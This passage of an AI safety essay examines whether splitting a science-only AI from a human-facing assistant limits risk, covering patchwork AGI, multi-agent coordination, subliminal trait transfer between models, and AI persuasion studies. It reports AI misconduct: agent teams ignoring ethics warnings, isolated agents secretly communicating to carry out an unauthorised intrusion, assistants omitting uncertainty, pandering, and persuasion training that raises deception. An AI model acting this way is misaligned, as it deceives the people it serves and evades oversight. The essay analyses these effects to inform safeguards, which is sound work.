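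The same problem arises when someone intends harm. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) that people can misuse models together even when each is safe by itself.

This supports checking the combined system as a whole, but it also suggests that the division of abilities makes a difference. If safety depends on context, the connections between the parts are a large part of that context. The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) goes further and argues that the pattern of connections mainly determines whether a group of AI agents is safe. One failure it describes is a cascade, in which an early judgement spreads from agent to agent whether or not it is correct. An assistant that accepted the science-only AI's performance figures without checking them and repeated them to a thousand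 school boards would cause a similar failure.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), a team based largely at Anthropic, tested directly whether well-behaved agents make a well-behaved group. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, they gave the same 12 business tasks to a single AI agent and to teams of agents that ran on the same model but had different jobs. Ten of the tasks were to write consultancy proposals, such as one on how a regional bank could increase its profits. These ten drew on cases in which US regulators had accused real companies of breaking the law. The other two tasks were to produce software.

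With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business goals but worse on ethics. Human raters, who didn't know which proposals came from teams, gave the single agents' proposals an average ethics score of 0.72 out of 1 and the teams' proposals 0.38. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more tasks, but more than three quarters of it remained with the refusals excluded.

The transcripts suggest two explanations. When a manager agent split up the work, agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, tended to ignore any ethical constraint that wasn't in their instructions. Some agents with broader jobs raised concerns, but the other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them.

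The experiment used the same model throughout, so it shows that how work is organised can change behaviour even when the underlying abilities stay much the same. This is evidence against the claim that the division makes no difference. It is also a problem for defenders of an adoption role, because dividing the work made the behaviour worse in this case, and an adoption role gives the assistant a narrow job by design.

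Teamwork does not always produce this effect, though. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consultancy tasks and almost vanished on a task about treating sepsis. It stayed the same on a task that involved recommending news articles, some of them false. Two OpenAI models mostly showed no gap, in one case because single agents scored poorly as well. Unlike the combined system, these teams consisted entirely of general models that understood people. Nobody has run the experiment with a science-only member.

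### Patchwork AGI

Restricting an AI to science keeps scientific ability apart from an understanding of people. If joining two specialised AIs produces something equivalent to one general AI, this separation may achieve little. Most research on AI safety has assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task that people routinely do, would be a single system. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) take seriously the "patchwork AGI hypothesis", which holds that general ability first appears in a group of agents that have complementary skills but are not AGIs individually.

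Their example is a financial report that a group of agents can produce, although no member could do so alone. Agent A, which is in charge, asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. In Spera's terms, the report is the output of a rule that needs several inputs.

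Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind think economics favours such groups because a cheap specialist is often good enough. The group might also include people. The researchers would still call it a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the AI agents set the goals, coordinated the work and hired human experts only for narrow tasks.

A patchwork AGI could be hard to notice, since there would be no single model to test. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest looking at what groups of agents can do. The main sign would be a network that routinely solves problems none of its members can solve alone, across enough subjects to count as general. Observers could track the hardest tasks that the best groups complete and how quickly new partnerships produce new abilities. They could also map which agents communicate and look for a stable cluster that exchanges a lot of information. If the change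 is gradual, a trend would be more informative than a threshold, but the change might also be sudden. In a theoretical model of agent populations, Puelma Touzel (2026), in *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine*, found that specialised roles can appear all at once when feedback between the agents passes a critical level.

The school project shows the main sign only faintly. Its two AIs do something together that neither can do alone, but the result is one product, and the agency sets the goal. The sign would be much stronger if a science-only AI worked on thousands of problems and an assistant arranged for people to adopt each answer. It would be stronger still if the assistant started to decide which problems were worth solving, though an assistant limited to adoption isn't allowed to do that.

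Even then, Tomašev and colleagues would not regard it as equivalent to a single AGI. They worry most about a patchwork that forms spontaneously, because developers who assemble one on purpose can build in safeguards. They also suggest that a group of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI. The agents have to exchange messages, which people can record, delay or block, whereas the reasoning inside one large model is difficult to inspect. Their hypothesis therefore supports the claim that separate AIs can add up to something powerful, but they also think the way the abilities are divided matters a great deal.

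### How well agents combine their skills

A patchwork AGI needs agents that work well together, and evidence suggests that they often don't. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in situations where several users shared a limited resource. In one, researchers' agents drew on a common computing budget. In another, patients' agents competed for appointments at a fully booked clinic. The experiments compared teams of agents, one per user, to a single coordinator that served everyone.

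The coordinator did better than the team in all four settings. With Claude Opus 5, it achieved 64% of the best possible result on the shared budget, compared with 30% for the team. Larger teams did especially poorly because many agents never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything on the shared budget fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16.

Simple instructions fixed much of this. When the researchers told every agent at the clinic to insist on a same-day appointment, act on relevant information from other callers and complete the booking before ending the call, the success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. The weakness therefore seems to come partly from how the agents interpret their job, which a manager can change with a few sentences of instructions.

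Agents also struggle when they share a goal. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), pairs of agents did worse than the best solo performance on problems that each could handle alone. Failures often began when one agent made up a fact that neither had stated. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El et al., 2026), teams of four models discussed test questions freely and then voted. The teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member, even when told which member was the expert. They usually recognised expertise well enough but averaged the expert's view with everyone else's. This averaging also made them hard to sabotage, because it diluted the views of a member instructed to mislead them.

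Whether a team of agents helps depends heavily on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with several kinds of team across 260 configurations, giving both the same computing budget. Teams ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent to 70% worse. They did worst on planning tasks in which each step depended on the one before, and best on financial analysis under a central coordinator. The financial report that Tomašev and colleagues chose as their example is very close to that second task, so it is realistic, but it comes from the kind of work that suits teams best.

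Most recent progress in frontier AI also seems to come from single agents. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) cites an interview in which Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination among agents and most of the rest to single agents that can work on a problem for a long time. This is evidence against the idea that general ability will appear in groups of agents first. It also makes a single general AI a more realistic alternative to the combined system than it seemed in 2025.

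Agents may not stay bad at coordinating. Paliskara and colleagues mention that many agents worked together on OpenAI's result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicts that developers will train agents to coordinate, because the gains from working in parallel will be too large to ignore as tasks get longer. Agents can also coordinate when nobody wants them to. Imas and colleagues describe security tests in July 2026 in which supposedly isolated agents found a way to communicate and carried out an unauthorised intrusion together.

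Poor coordination is also a weak safeguard. In the experiments by Shen and colleagues, teams behaved badly partly because a warning from one agent didn't reach the agent that wrote the final proposal. The combined system could fail in the same way if the science-only AI reported that an air cleaner's lifetime was uncertain and the assistant left this out of its letters.

This kind of harm needs only one handover, which even agents that are bad at coordinating can manage. The two AIs would need much more coordination to adapt to each other, for instance by changing the design over many rounds until its flaws were the ones a particular board was least likely to notice. Present agents struggle with this kind of joint work, and the agency can make it harder by controlling what the assistant sends back to the science-only AI.

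## What passes between the science system and the assistant

In the school project, the agency decides what passes between the science-only AI and the human-facing assistant. Information about people can reach the science-only AI when somebody writes its task or reports how people received its designs, or when developers train it on the assistant's output. The assistant can also distort people's judgement of a design without sending anything back to the science-only AI. The agency can restrict each of these channels, but doing so takes time or money, or lowers quality.

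### Setting the task

The agency starts with a vague goal of healthier classrooms that teachers and parents will accept. The science-only AI needs numbers, and an assistant could supply them within seconds. The assistant might well account for things that an official would forget, such as the risk of children putting their fingers near a fan.

The rule in *Thoughts on Human Models* keeps assistants out of this job, but the essay also explains that the job is hard because explicit specifications usually leave out something people care about. Kumar and Garrabrant found it hard to see how anyone could automate the work without modelling humans.

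Suppose the agency uses the assistant anyway. The assistant predicts that school boards will like a unit that visibly does something, so it adds to the specification a panel that glows more brightly as the filter collects dust, and makes the panel's brightness worth a fifth of the total score. Every term in the specification is still physical, but the science-only AI now gives up some air cleaning to make the panel brighter, even though it has no information about school boards. Inspectors who searched it for reasoning about people would find none, because the assistant did that reasoning and passed on only the conclusion.

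Officials could fill in a fixed form instead. A form with ten fields, each accepting one of 100 values, can carry at most 10 × log₂ 100 ≈ 66 bits of information. A page of ordinary English carries a few thousand. Sixty-six bits are far too few to teach an AI how people think, although a thousand forms could carry about as much as twenty pages.

The form limits how much information gets through, but brightness could still be one of the ten fields, so officials would also need an engineering or medical reason for each field. The main drawback is that they will forget things and may not notice until a prototype arrives. They could ask the assistant what they have overlooked and then write the specification themselves. That seems a reasonable compromise for an air cleaner, as long as they don't just copy the answer.

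### Choosing among designs

When reviewers repeatedly reject designs, the process favours designs whose flaws they miss. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation, and it can happen even if the science-only AI has no model of humans. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes a worse guide to a goal once people select for it. A simple calculation shows how much quality the agency could lose.

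The science-only AI produces 100 designs. Each has a quality, which is how well it would work, and an appeal, which is everything else that makes a school board like it. Quality and appeal are independent and normally distributed with mean 0. Quality has variance 1, and appeal has variance *a*. The boards choose the design with the highest sum of quality and appeal.

If appeal plays no part, the expected quality of the chosen design is the expected value of the largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution. The exact formula, which Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, sets out for any position in the ranking, becomes

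100 ∫ *x* Φ(*x*)⁹⁹ φ(*x*) d*x* ≈ 2.51,

where the integral runs over all values of *x*, φ is the density of the distribution and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a draw falls below *x*. A shortcut from Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, is (0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴ for *n* draws, which gives 2.50 for 100.

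When appeal counts, the sum of quality and appeal has variance 1 + *a*, so the highest sum is 2.51 × √(1 + *a*) on average. Quality makes up an average of 1/(1 + *a*) of that sum, so the expected quality of the chosen design is 2.51/√(1 + *a*).

| Variance of appeal | Expected quality of the chosen design | Expected appeal of the chosen design | Designs needed for the same quality if boards judged quality alone |
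|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 | About 16 |
| 4 | 1.12 | 4.49 | Between 4 and 5 |

In the last row, the standard deviation of appeal is twice that of quality. The agency has paid for 100 designs but gets the benefit of fewer than five. Producing more designs raises the expected quality only slowly. Even with 10,000, it would be about 1.72, which is still lower than with 100 designs when appeal has variance 1.

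The chosen design is still better than average in every row, but this depends on the assumptions. The Alignment Forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* covers errors that don't follow a normal distribution. If appeal has a heavy-tailed distribution, where extreme values are much more common, very strong selection can favour designs almost entirely for their extreme appeal, and their expected quality then falls back towards the average.

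More appealing designs may also be lower in quality. If a handsome casing takes money from the filter, appeal and quality are negatively correlated. With a variance of 4 for appeal and a correlation of −0.5, the expected quality of the chosen design is 0, so choosing among 100 designs is no better than picking one at random, and with a stronger negative correlation it is worse than random.

So far the science-only AI has learned nothing about people, because the boards have only picked from a list. It would start to learn about them if developers trained it on the winning designs. If each new batch varies as widely as the last but centres on the previous winner, then with the figures in the last row, each round adds 1.12 to quality and 4.49 to appeal. After five rounds the AI would be very good at producing designs that boards like. It would have learned what amounts to a human model as a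 by-product, even if it had no concept of a board.

*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) analyses a related incentive, using a mathematical model in which AI systems compete to be chosen by a human evaluator. The systems gain only from being chosen and have no separate incentive to mislead her. Even so, a system that lacks real knowledge of the answer learns to pander by giving moderate answers, which are more likely to fit what the evaluator privately knows. This requires little knowledge of psychology, because the system mainly needs to know which answers are usual. A science-only AI that developers reward for winning over school boards could learn to submit conventional designs in the same way.

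A field trial shows how much a proposal's appeal can differ from its results. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea about language processing to carry out, from either a human expert or an AI agent. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on the work. Beforehand, expert reviewers rated the likely effectiveness of the AI's ideas at 6.00 out of 10 and the human ideas at 4.83. Afterwards, reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from gave the AI's ideas 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78.

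The AI's ideas clearly dropped more than the human ones, but they may have ended up below the human ideas by chance, since there were only 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model. Still, the size of the drop suggests that reviewers can reward qualities in a written proposal that don't hold up when the idea is tested.

The agency could avoid most of the problem by choosing designs on measured results, but testing 100 ideas at 103 hours each would take more than 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's work. It would be faster to let boards reject designs and send their reasons back to the science-only AI only when an official can restate them as physical requirements. For example, "it blocks the whiteboard" would become a maximum height, while "it looks cheap" would stay with the agency. Under this rule, the science-only AI may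 keep designing air cleaners that work well but that nobody buys because they are ugly.

### The case for the design

School boards usually read letters and summaries rather than engineering drawings. In the combined system, the assistant writes those documents, so the boards' approval is partly a response to its writing. A favourable review can therefore become weaker evidence if the reviewers rely on an assistant that understands them, even when the science-only AI has no understanding of people.

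The assistant can leave out important uncertainty without saying anything false. The science-only AI might predict that a filter will last 4,000 hours, with a plausible range of 900 to 9,000. A classroom uses its air cleaner for perhaps 1,100 hours a year, so the assistant tells the board to expect about three and a half years of service. That is a fair translation of the central estimate and much easier to read than the original, but it leaves out the chance that the filter will fail before the end of the first school year.

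A science-only AI writing the case for its own design would lack knowledge of what readers find convincing, so a weak point would probably stay visible. An assistant that makes the same material readable has to choose what to put first and what to leave out. Even if it tries to be helpful, it may omit the awkward details that an auditor most needs.

The agency can protect the audit by holding it before any advocacy, because engineers who have already read a persuasive case may test the points it raises and overlook the rest. The engineers would receive the drawings and predictions directly from the science-only AI, then build and test some units. They would sign a short record of what they measured, what they didn't test and where the predictions were uncertain. The assistant would see the design only after they had signed, and it would include the record in every letter it wrote.

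They should also choose from the full set of designs. If the assistant cuts 100 designs to a shortlist of three, it has already done most of the selecting, and a careful audit of those three can't reveal a better design that it dropped.

This arrangement uses a lot of skilled labour, and it may not work for some results. A science-only AI can't tell which step will confuse a human reader, so its explanations may be very hard to follow. If the engineers ask the assistant to explain, it again influences the audit. They can often do without an explanation when a computer or an instrument can check the result. But the auditors of a transit plan may need help to understand it, and they have no instrument to check the explanation they get.

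The agency could ask the assistant to explain technical terms without asking for its view of the design, but an explanation can still make a weak argument sound stronger than it is. Many experiments have tested how strongly an assistant's writing can influence people's judgement.

### Learning from the other system's output

Training a science-only AI on text that an assistant wrote is the most direct way to give it a model of humans. Developers have good reasons to do this, since an assistant can produce thousands of clear worked solutions cheaply. They may also build the science-only AI by distillation, which means training one model to reproduce another's output. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) mentions distilling a general model as one way to make a narrow one.

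Developers could remove every passage about people from the assistant's text before they use it. Research on subliminal learning suggests that this may not be enough, because a model can pick up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published a version of their work in 2026. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes that work and tests its main condition.

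In the standard experiment, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, then ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. They keep only answers that consist entirely of numbers in the right format. They then train a "student" model, which starts as a copy of the same base model, on those lists without the instruction. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the owl.

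The strength of the effect depends heavily on the training method. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained student models on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats. A student answered "cat" when asked for its favourite animal 3% of the time if training could adjust all its parameters, but 87% of the time if it could adjust only a very small add-on. Developers often use such add-ons to save money. Other methods that keep a student close to its original state also strengthened the effect, although one might expect them to limit it.

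Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and the student had to share a base model. Their mathematical explanation is that when two models start from the same parameters, training one on the other's output moves it in a similar direction, whatever the output is about. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traced the effect to a particular shift in the model's internal activity. The instruction to love cats produces this shift in the teacher, and the student learns a similar shift from the numbers. Models from different families represent concepts differently, so the numbers from one carry little information about the corresponding shift in another.

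Tang and colleagues found that the need for a shared base model isn't absolute. They worked mainly with small models of 160 million parameters and compared students with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased model. When teacher and student shared a base model, 97% of the students preferred the chosen animal more strongly than any control did, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among those students. When the models differed in both their initial parameters and the order of their training data, 19% of the students exceeded every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

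Using different base models for the teacher and student did much less to prevent traits from passing between them when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word instead of from finished text. In these experiments, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Developers who want to keep the two AIs separate should therefore be especially careful not to train one on the other's probabilities.

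Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) calls it fragile and reports that it disappeared when training could change every parameter. In one of the paper's tests, a student named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4% of answers when given the same opening instructions as in training, and in 12.9% when given none. Feng and colleagues dispute part of this account because they think the earlier team didn't adjust the speed of training properly. Tang and colleagues found the effect in a small model even when training changed every parameter. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also describes the effect as brittle and leaves tests on closed frontier models to future work.

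A preference for cats is very different from an understanding of people. Blank and colleagues found that a trait passed to the student only if the corresponding shift could already change the model's behaviour. For four animals the shift had no effect, and students didn't learn to prefer them. If a science-only AI has never learned what people are like, a hidden signal probably has very little existing knowledge to activate. The danger is greater if the "science-only" AI began as a general model and developers then tried to suppress its understanding of people. That understanding may remain, and sharing a base model with the assistant makes it easier for the assistant's output to pass on habits of using it.

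An assistant can also pass on a trait by choosing from data it didn't write. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) discusses a method that starts with existing pairs of better and worse answers. It keeps the pairs in which an instruction such as "flatter the user" would most increase a model's preference for the better answer. Training on the selected pairs passes on the trait, even to student models with a different base model. An assistant that only picked which designs went into the science-only AI's next round of training could conceivably influence it this way, although nobody has tested this with engineering designs.

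Hu and colleagues also offer a way to screen data. They search for the instruction that would make a dataset as predictable as possible, since in theory this is the instruction the teacher received. In tests with four animals, the search produced a readable instruction that named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, while seven other search methods never did. The method even worked on some datasets from which students had learned nothing. It would probably be less useful against a general understanding of people, which no short instruction sums up.

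The safest arrangement is to train the science-only AI from scratch on data that no assistant has written, scored or selected. This would be expensive because developers could not start from a general model.

Training in the other direction also carries a risk. If developers train the assistant on the science-only AI's designs, it gains scientific ability along with its understanding of people, and the agency moves back towards a single general AI, even if the designs contain no hidden signal. The agency could instead give the assistant only the engineers' record for the current project, but the assistant would then give weaker answers when a school's own engineer asks a difficult question.

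All these effects can occur without either AI planning them, but Bengio and colleagues also warn that narrow AIs could collude.

### Asking people only for social facts

Some problems can't be solved without information about people. In his 2021 conversation with Shah, Garrabrant suggested how a problem-solving process might use such information without building it into its reasoning. He was discussing methods that break a hard question into smaller ones, and he thought the best version should work almost as well if "well-intentioned aliens" replaced the humans inside it. For a social problem, the aliens would still break down all the questions themselves and would consult humans only about social facts. He was very tentative and said he might be wrong.

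A listener had already objected that people in such a process would have to pretend to know nothing about society except what someone had written on paper. A science-only AI wouldn't have to pretend, and it could work on the air cleaner and send the agency a question whenever it lacked a fact. Officials could log the questions, refuse some, and count how much information they had given away. This is an advantage over an AI that has learned about people from millions of documents.

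Many of the science-only AI's questions would cause little trouble. The height of a desk and the hours a classroom is in use are facts about people, but they are measurements that don't help anyone persuade a school board. A question about whether teachers will switch the air-cleaning unit off is harder. The AI has a legitimate reason to ask, because a design that works perfectly in the laboratory will clean no air if teachers find the draught annoying and turn it off. But the answer is a prediction of how people will react to the AI's own work, and a long series of such answers would amount to a human model.

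It also matters whether the assistant or officials answer the science-only AI's questions. If the assistant does, its model of people becomes part of the design process, and the science-only AI can draw on more of that model by submitting more questions. Using officials is slower, but a person then handles each answer and can ask why the AI needs the information.

A workable rule might allow questions about physical conditions and refuse questions about what people believe or approve of. Behaviour such as switching off a fan falls between the two. The agency could install 20 units, record how many hours each one runs and return only the average to the science-only AI. The AI would then get a number instead of a theory of how teachers behave. But if the agency repeated the trial for every new design, it would again be selecting designs by how people react to them.

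## Persuasion by AI assistants

An assistant's letters can weaken a school board's judgement of an air cleaner even if the agency lets nothing flow back to the science-only AI. How much this matters depends on how strongly the assistant can influence its readers and for how long. Most experiments on this concern politics. A few trials are closer to the adoption role because they had AI models encourage people to get a vaccine or cut their carbon emissions.

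### How far a conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 participants in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for one side, then rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and, in the average condition, moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A month after talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

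A conversation with GPT-4o was also 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and for the larger GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. So an assistant that answers a board's questions as they come up would probably influence the board more than one that only sends letters.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested AI persuasion during real elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The researchers randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. A fourth experiment concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. After three to five exchanges, preferences shifted by more than political advertising usually achieves, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might not appear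 in a real campaign, because participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

The more useful comparison for the agency is between an assistant and a skilled official. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in typed conversations about British policy. One group was made up of debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes. Most of the debaters later returned for coaching, where they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

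| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | 13.9 |

The unrestricted AI wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

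An assistant's advantage over world-class debaters is the objection's first good reason for treating an assistant as more dangerous than an official. But the advantage seems to come from how much the assistant writes and how fast, which the agency can limit. An assistant that writes short, slow replies may persuade each board about as well as a very good official, although it could still write to thousands of boards at the same time.

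Most of the effect faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Fading offers less protection when people decide only once. A board that votes to buy 200 air cleaners in the week after a conversation will own them for years, even if its members lose their enthusiasm within months.

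### Volume and accuracy

In the 2025 experiments, the models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information. Models told to use facts and evidence shifted listeners' views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Some more psychological techniques, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than only telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model personal information about the listener added only about 0.4 points.

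This counts slightly against premise 1 of the objection, which assumes that a capable human model is what makes an AI dangerous. If the number of facts matters more than insight into the individual listener, a science-only AI that produced a long technical case for its own design might persuade people more than its developers expected. It would probably still be much less persuasive than an assistant, because the facts have to address the listener's doubts and be written in readable language.

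One kind of human model also clearly made AI more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading AI generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of open-weight models. It raised the effect of a small one, with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. An agency, or anyone else, could therefore get a strongly persuasive AI without access to the largest models.

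Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Across all the 2025 experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to use facts and evidence and 78% under other instructions. Choosing replies by their predicted persuasiveness lowered the accuracy of the published models by 2.2 percentage points.

The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would raise the shift from 9.4 points to 15.9, and to 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. Checkable claims per conversation would rise from 5.6 to 22.1, and the inaccurate share from 16.0% to 29.7%. Multiplying these averages gives roughly six or seven false claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition.

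The assistants' persuasiveness doesn't seem to depend on false claims. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In the 2026 contest with human experts, accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion. Each claim an honest assistant makes should therefore be about as persuasive as a false one, but the assistant may run out of claims. The engineers' record of an air cleaner might contain a dozen facts that matter to a school board, and an assistant under pressure to supply 25 would have to find the rest elsewhere or make them up.

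Readers are poor at noticing inaccurate claims. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The correlation was only 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This supports Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about audits. If the people who judge a design learn about it from an assistant, their confidence in what they have read is almost no evidence that it is true.

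### From opinion to action

An agency that wants clean air in classrooms needs school boards to spend money on it, and people who agree with a cause don't always act on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 UK adults to talk to an AI about a real petition, such as one against facial recognition, or about an unrelated subject. Participants could then sign the petition with their name and email address. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 points in the second.

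The strategies that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of growing commitments raised it by 20.6. A model free to combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

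These results suggest that an assistant judged by how many boards buy air cleaners would gradually explain less. It would win more votes by finding members who are already sympathetic and leading them step by step from a general wish for healthy children to a promise to vote yes. Some of that is ordinary campaigning, but securing commitments in steps works partly because people dislike contradicting themselves, regardless of how good the filters are.

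Two vaccine trials come closer to the adoption role, since the vaccines already existed and had good evidence behind them. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot with 2,671 parents of girls in 180 school classes in China. HPV is a virus that causes almost all cervical cancer. Parents in half the classes could use the chatbot for two weeks. It ran on GPT-4 and drew on a database that public health experts had checked.

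In the chatbot group, 7.1% of parents had their daughter vaccinated or made an appointment, compared with 1.8% in the other group. Most of these parents had made appointments, which they reported themselves. Only 1.3% of girls in the chatbot group and 0.1% in the other group received a vaccine during the two weeks, partly because the most popular version was scarce. Almost half the chatbot group consulted a health professional, compared with 17.6% of the other group.

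The chatbot made no significant difference to parents' willingness to vaccinate or their confidence in the vaccine. More than 70% of parents in both groups were willing at the start, so the chatbot probably helped some of them act on a decision they had nearly made. Regular reminders to use the chatbot may also have contributed by keeping the vaccine in parents' minds.

The comparison group in China received only the usual local promotion. Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* describes a harder test, which Neil Sehgal and colleagues ran with nearly 1,300 participants in the United States, Britain and Canada. They compared two chatbots with no intervention and with official health information that took parents a few minutes to read. The chatbots raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 0.48 and 0.33 standard deviations, a measure of the spread in people's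 answers, according to the results on cancer.fr (2026). The official material raised it by 0.53. After 45 days, the chatbots' effect had disappeared, but the official material still had a modest effect. None of the three increased the number of vaccinations that parents reported.

Evidence on clean technology is thinner. Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI*, recruited 1,201 Americans who already worried about climate change. Those who talked to an AI that had facts about emissions and instructions to personalise its advice expressed stronger intentions to take effective steps than those who searched the web, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. These steps included one-off changes such as installing a heat pump. An assistant without the extra facts did almost as well, and support for climate policies didn't change.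 The researchers measured only intentions, not whether people acted on them.

An AI conversation can sometimes get people who are already willing to act to do so, but it doesn't reliably work better than a good leaflet. That weakens the agency's reason for using an assistant to persuade people. If a clear page from the health department works as well, the agency could use the assistant only for questions the page doesn't answer.

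### Training on what wins

The models in most of these experiments were persuasive because someone told them to be. A company or agency could go further and train an assistant on its own successful attempts at persuasion. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tried this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The models wrote sales pitches for real products, statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. They produced competing versions of each text, and 20 simulated people, all played by another AI model, chose between them. One method trained the writing models on the winning versions. The other also trained them to predict what the simulated readers had thought, which in effect gave them a better model of humans. The writing models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

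In El and Zou's headline figures, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. For the election models, vote share rose by 4.9%, disinformation by 22.3% and populist rhetoric by 12.5%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5%, disinformation by 188.6% and encouragement of harmful behaviour by 16.3%.

The gains are percentage points above an even split when the trained model competed with its original version, and the rises in deception are relative to starting rates that were often very low. The sales and election pairs combine results from different training runs. For example, the run that gained 6.3 points in sales had a 5.7% rise in deceptive marketing, and the 14.0% rise came from a run that gained 5.9 points. The table matches each gain with the change in false or misleading content from the same run, using the method that included readers' thoughts.

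| Task and model | Share of contests won against the original model | False or misleading texts before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

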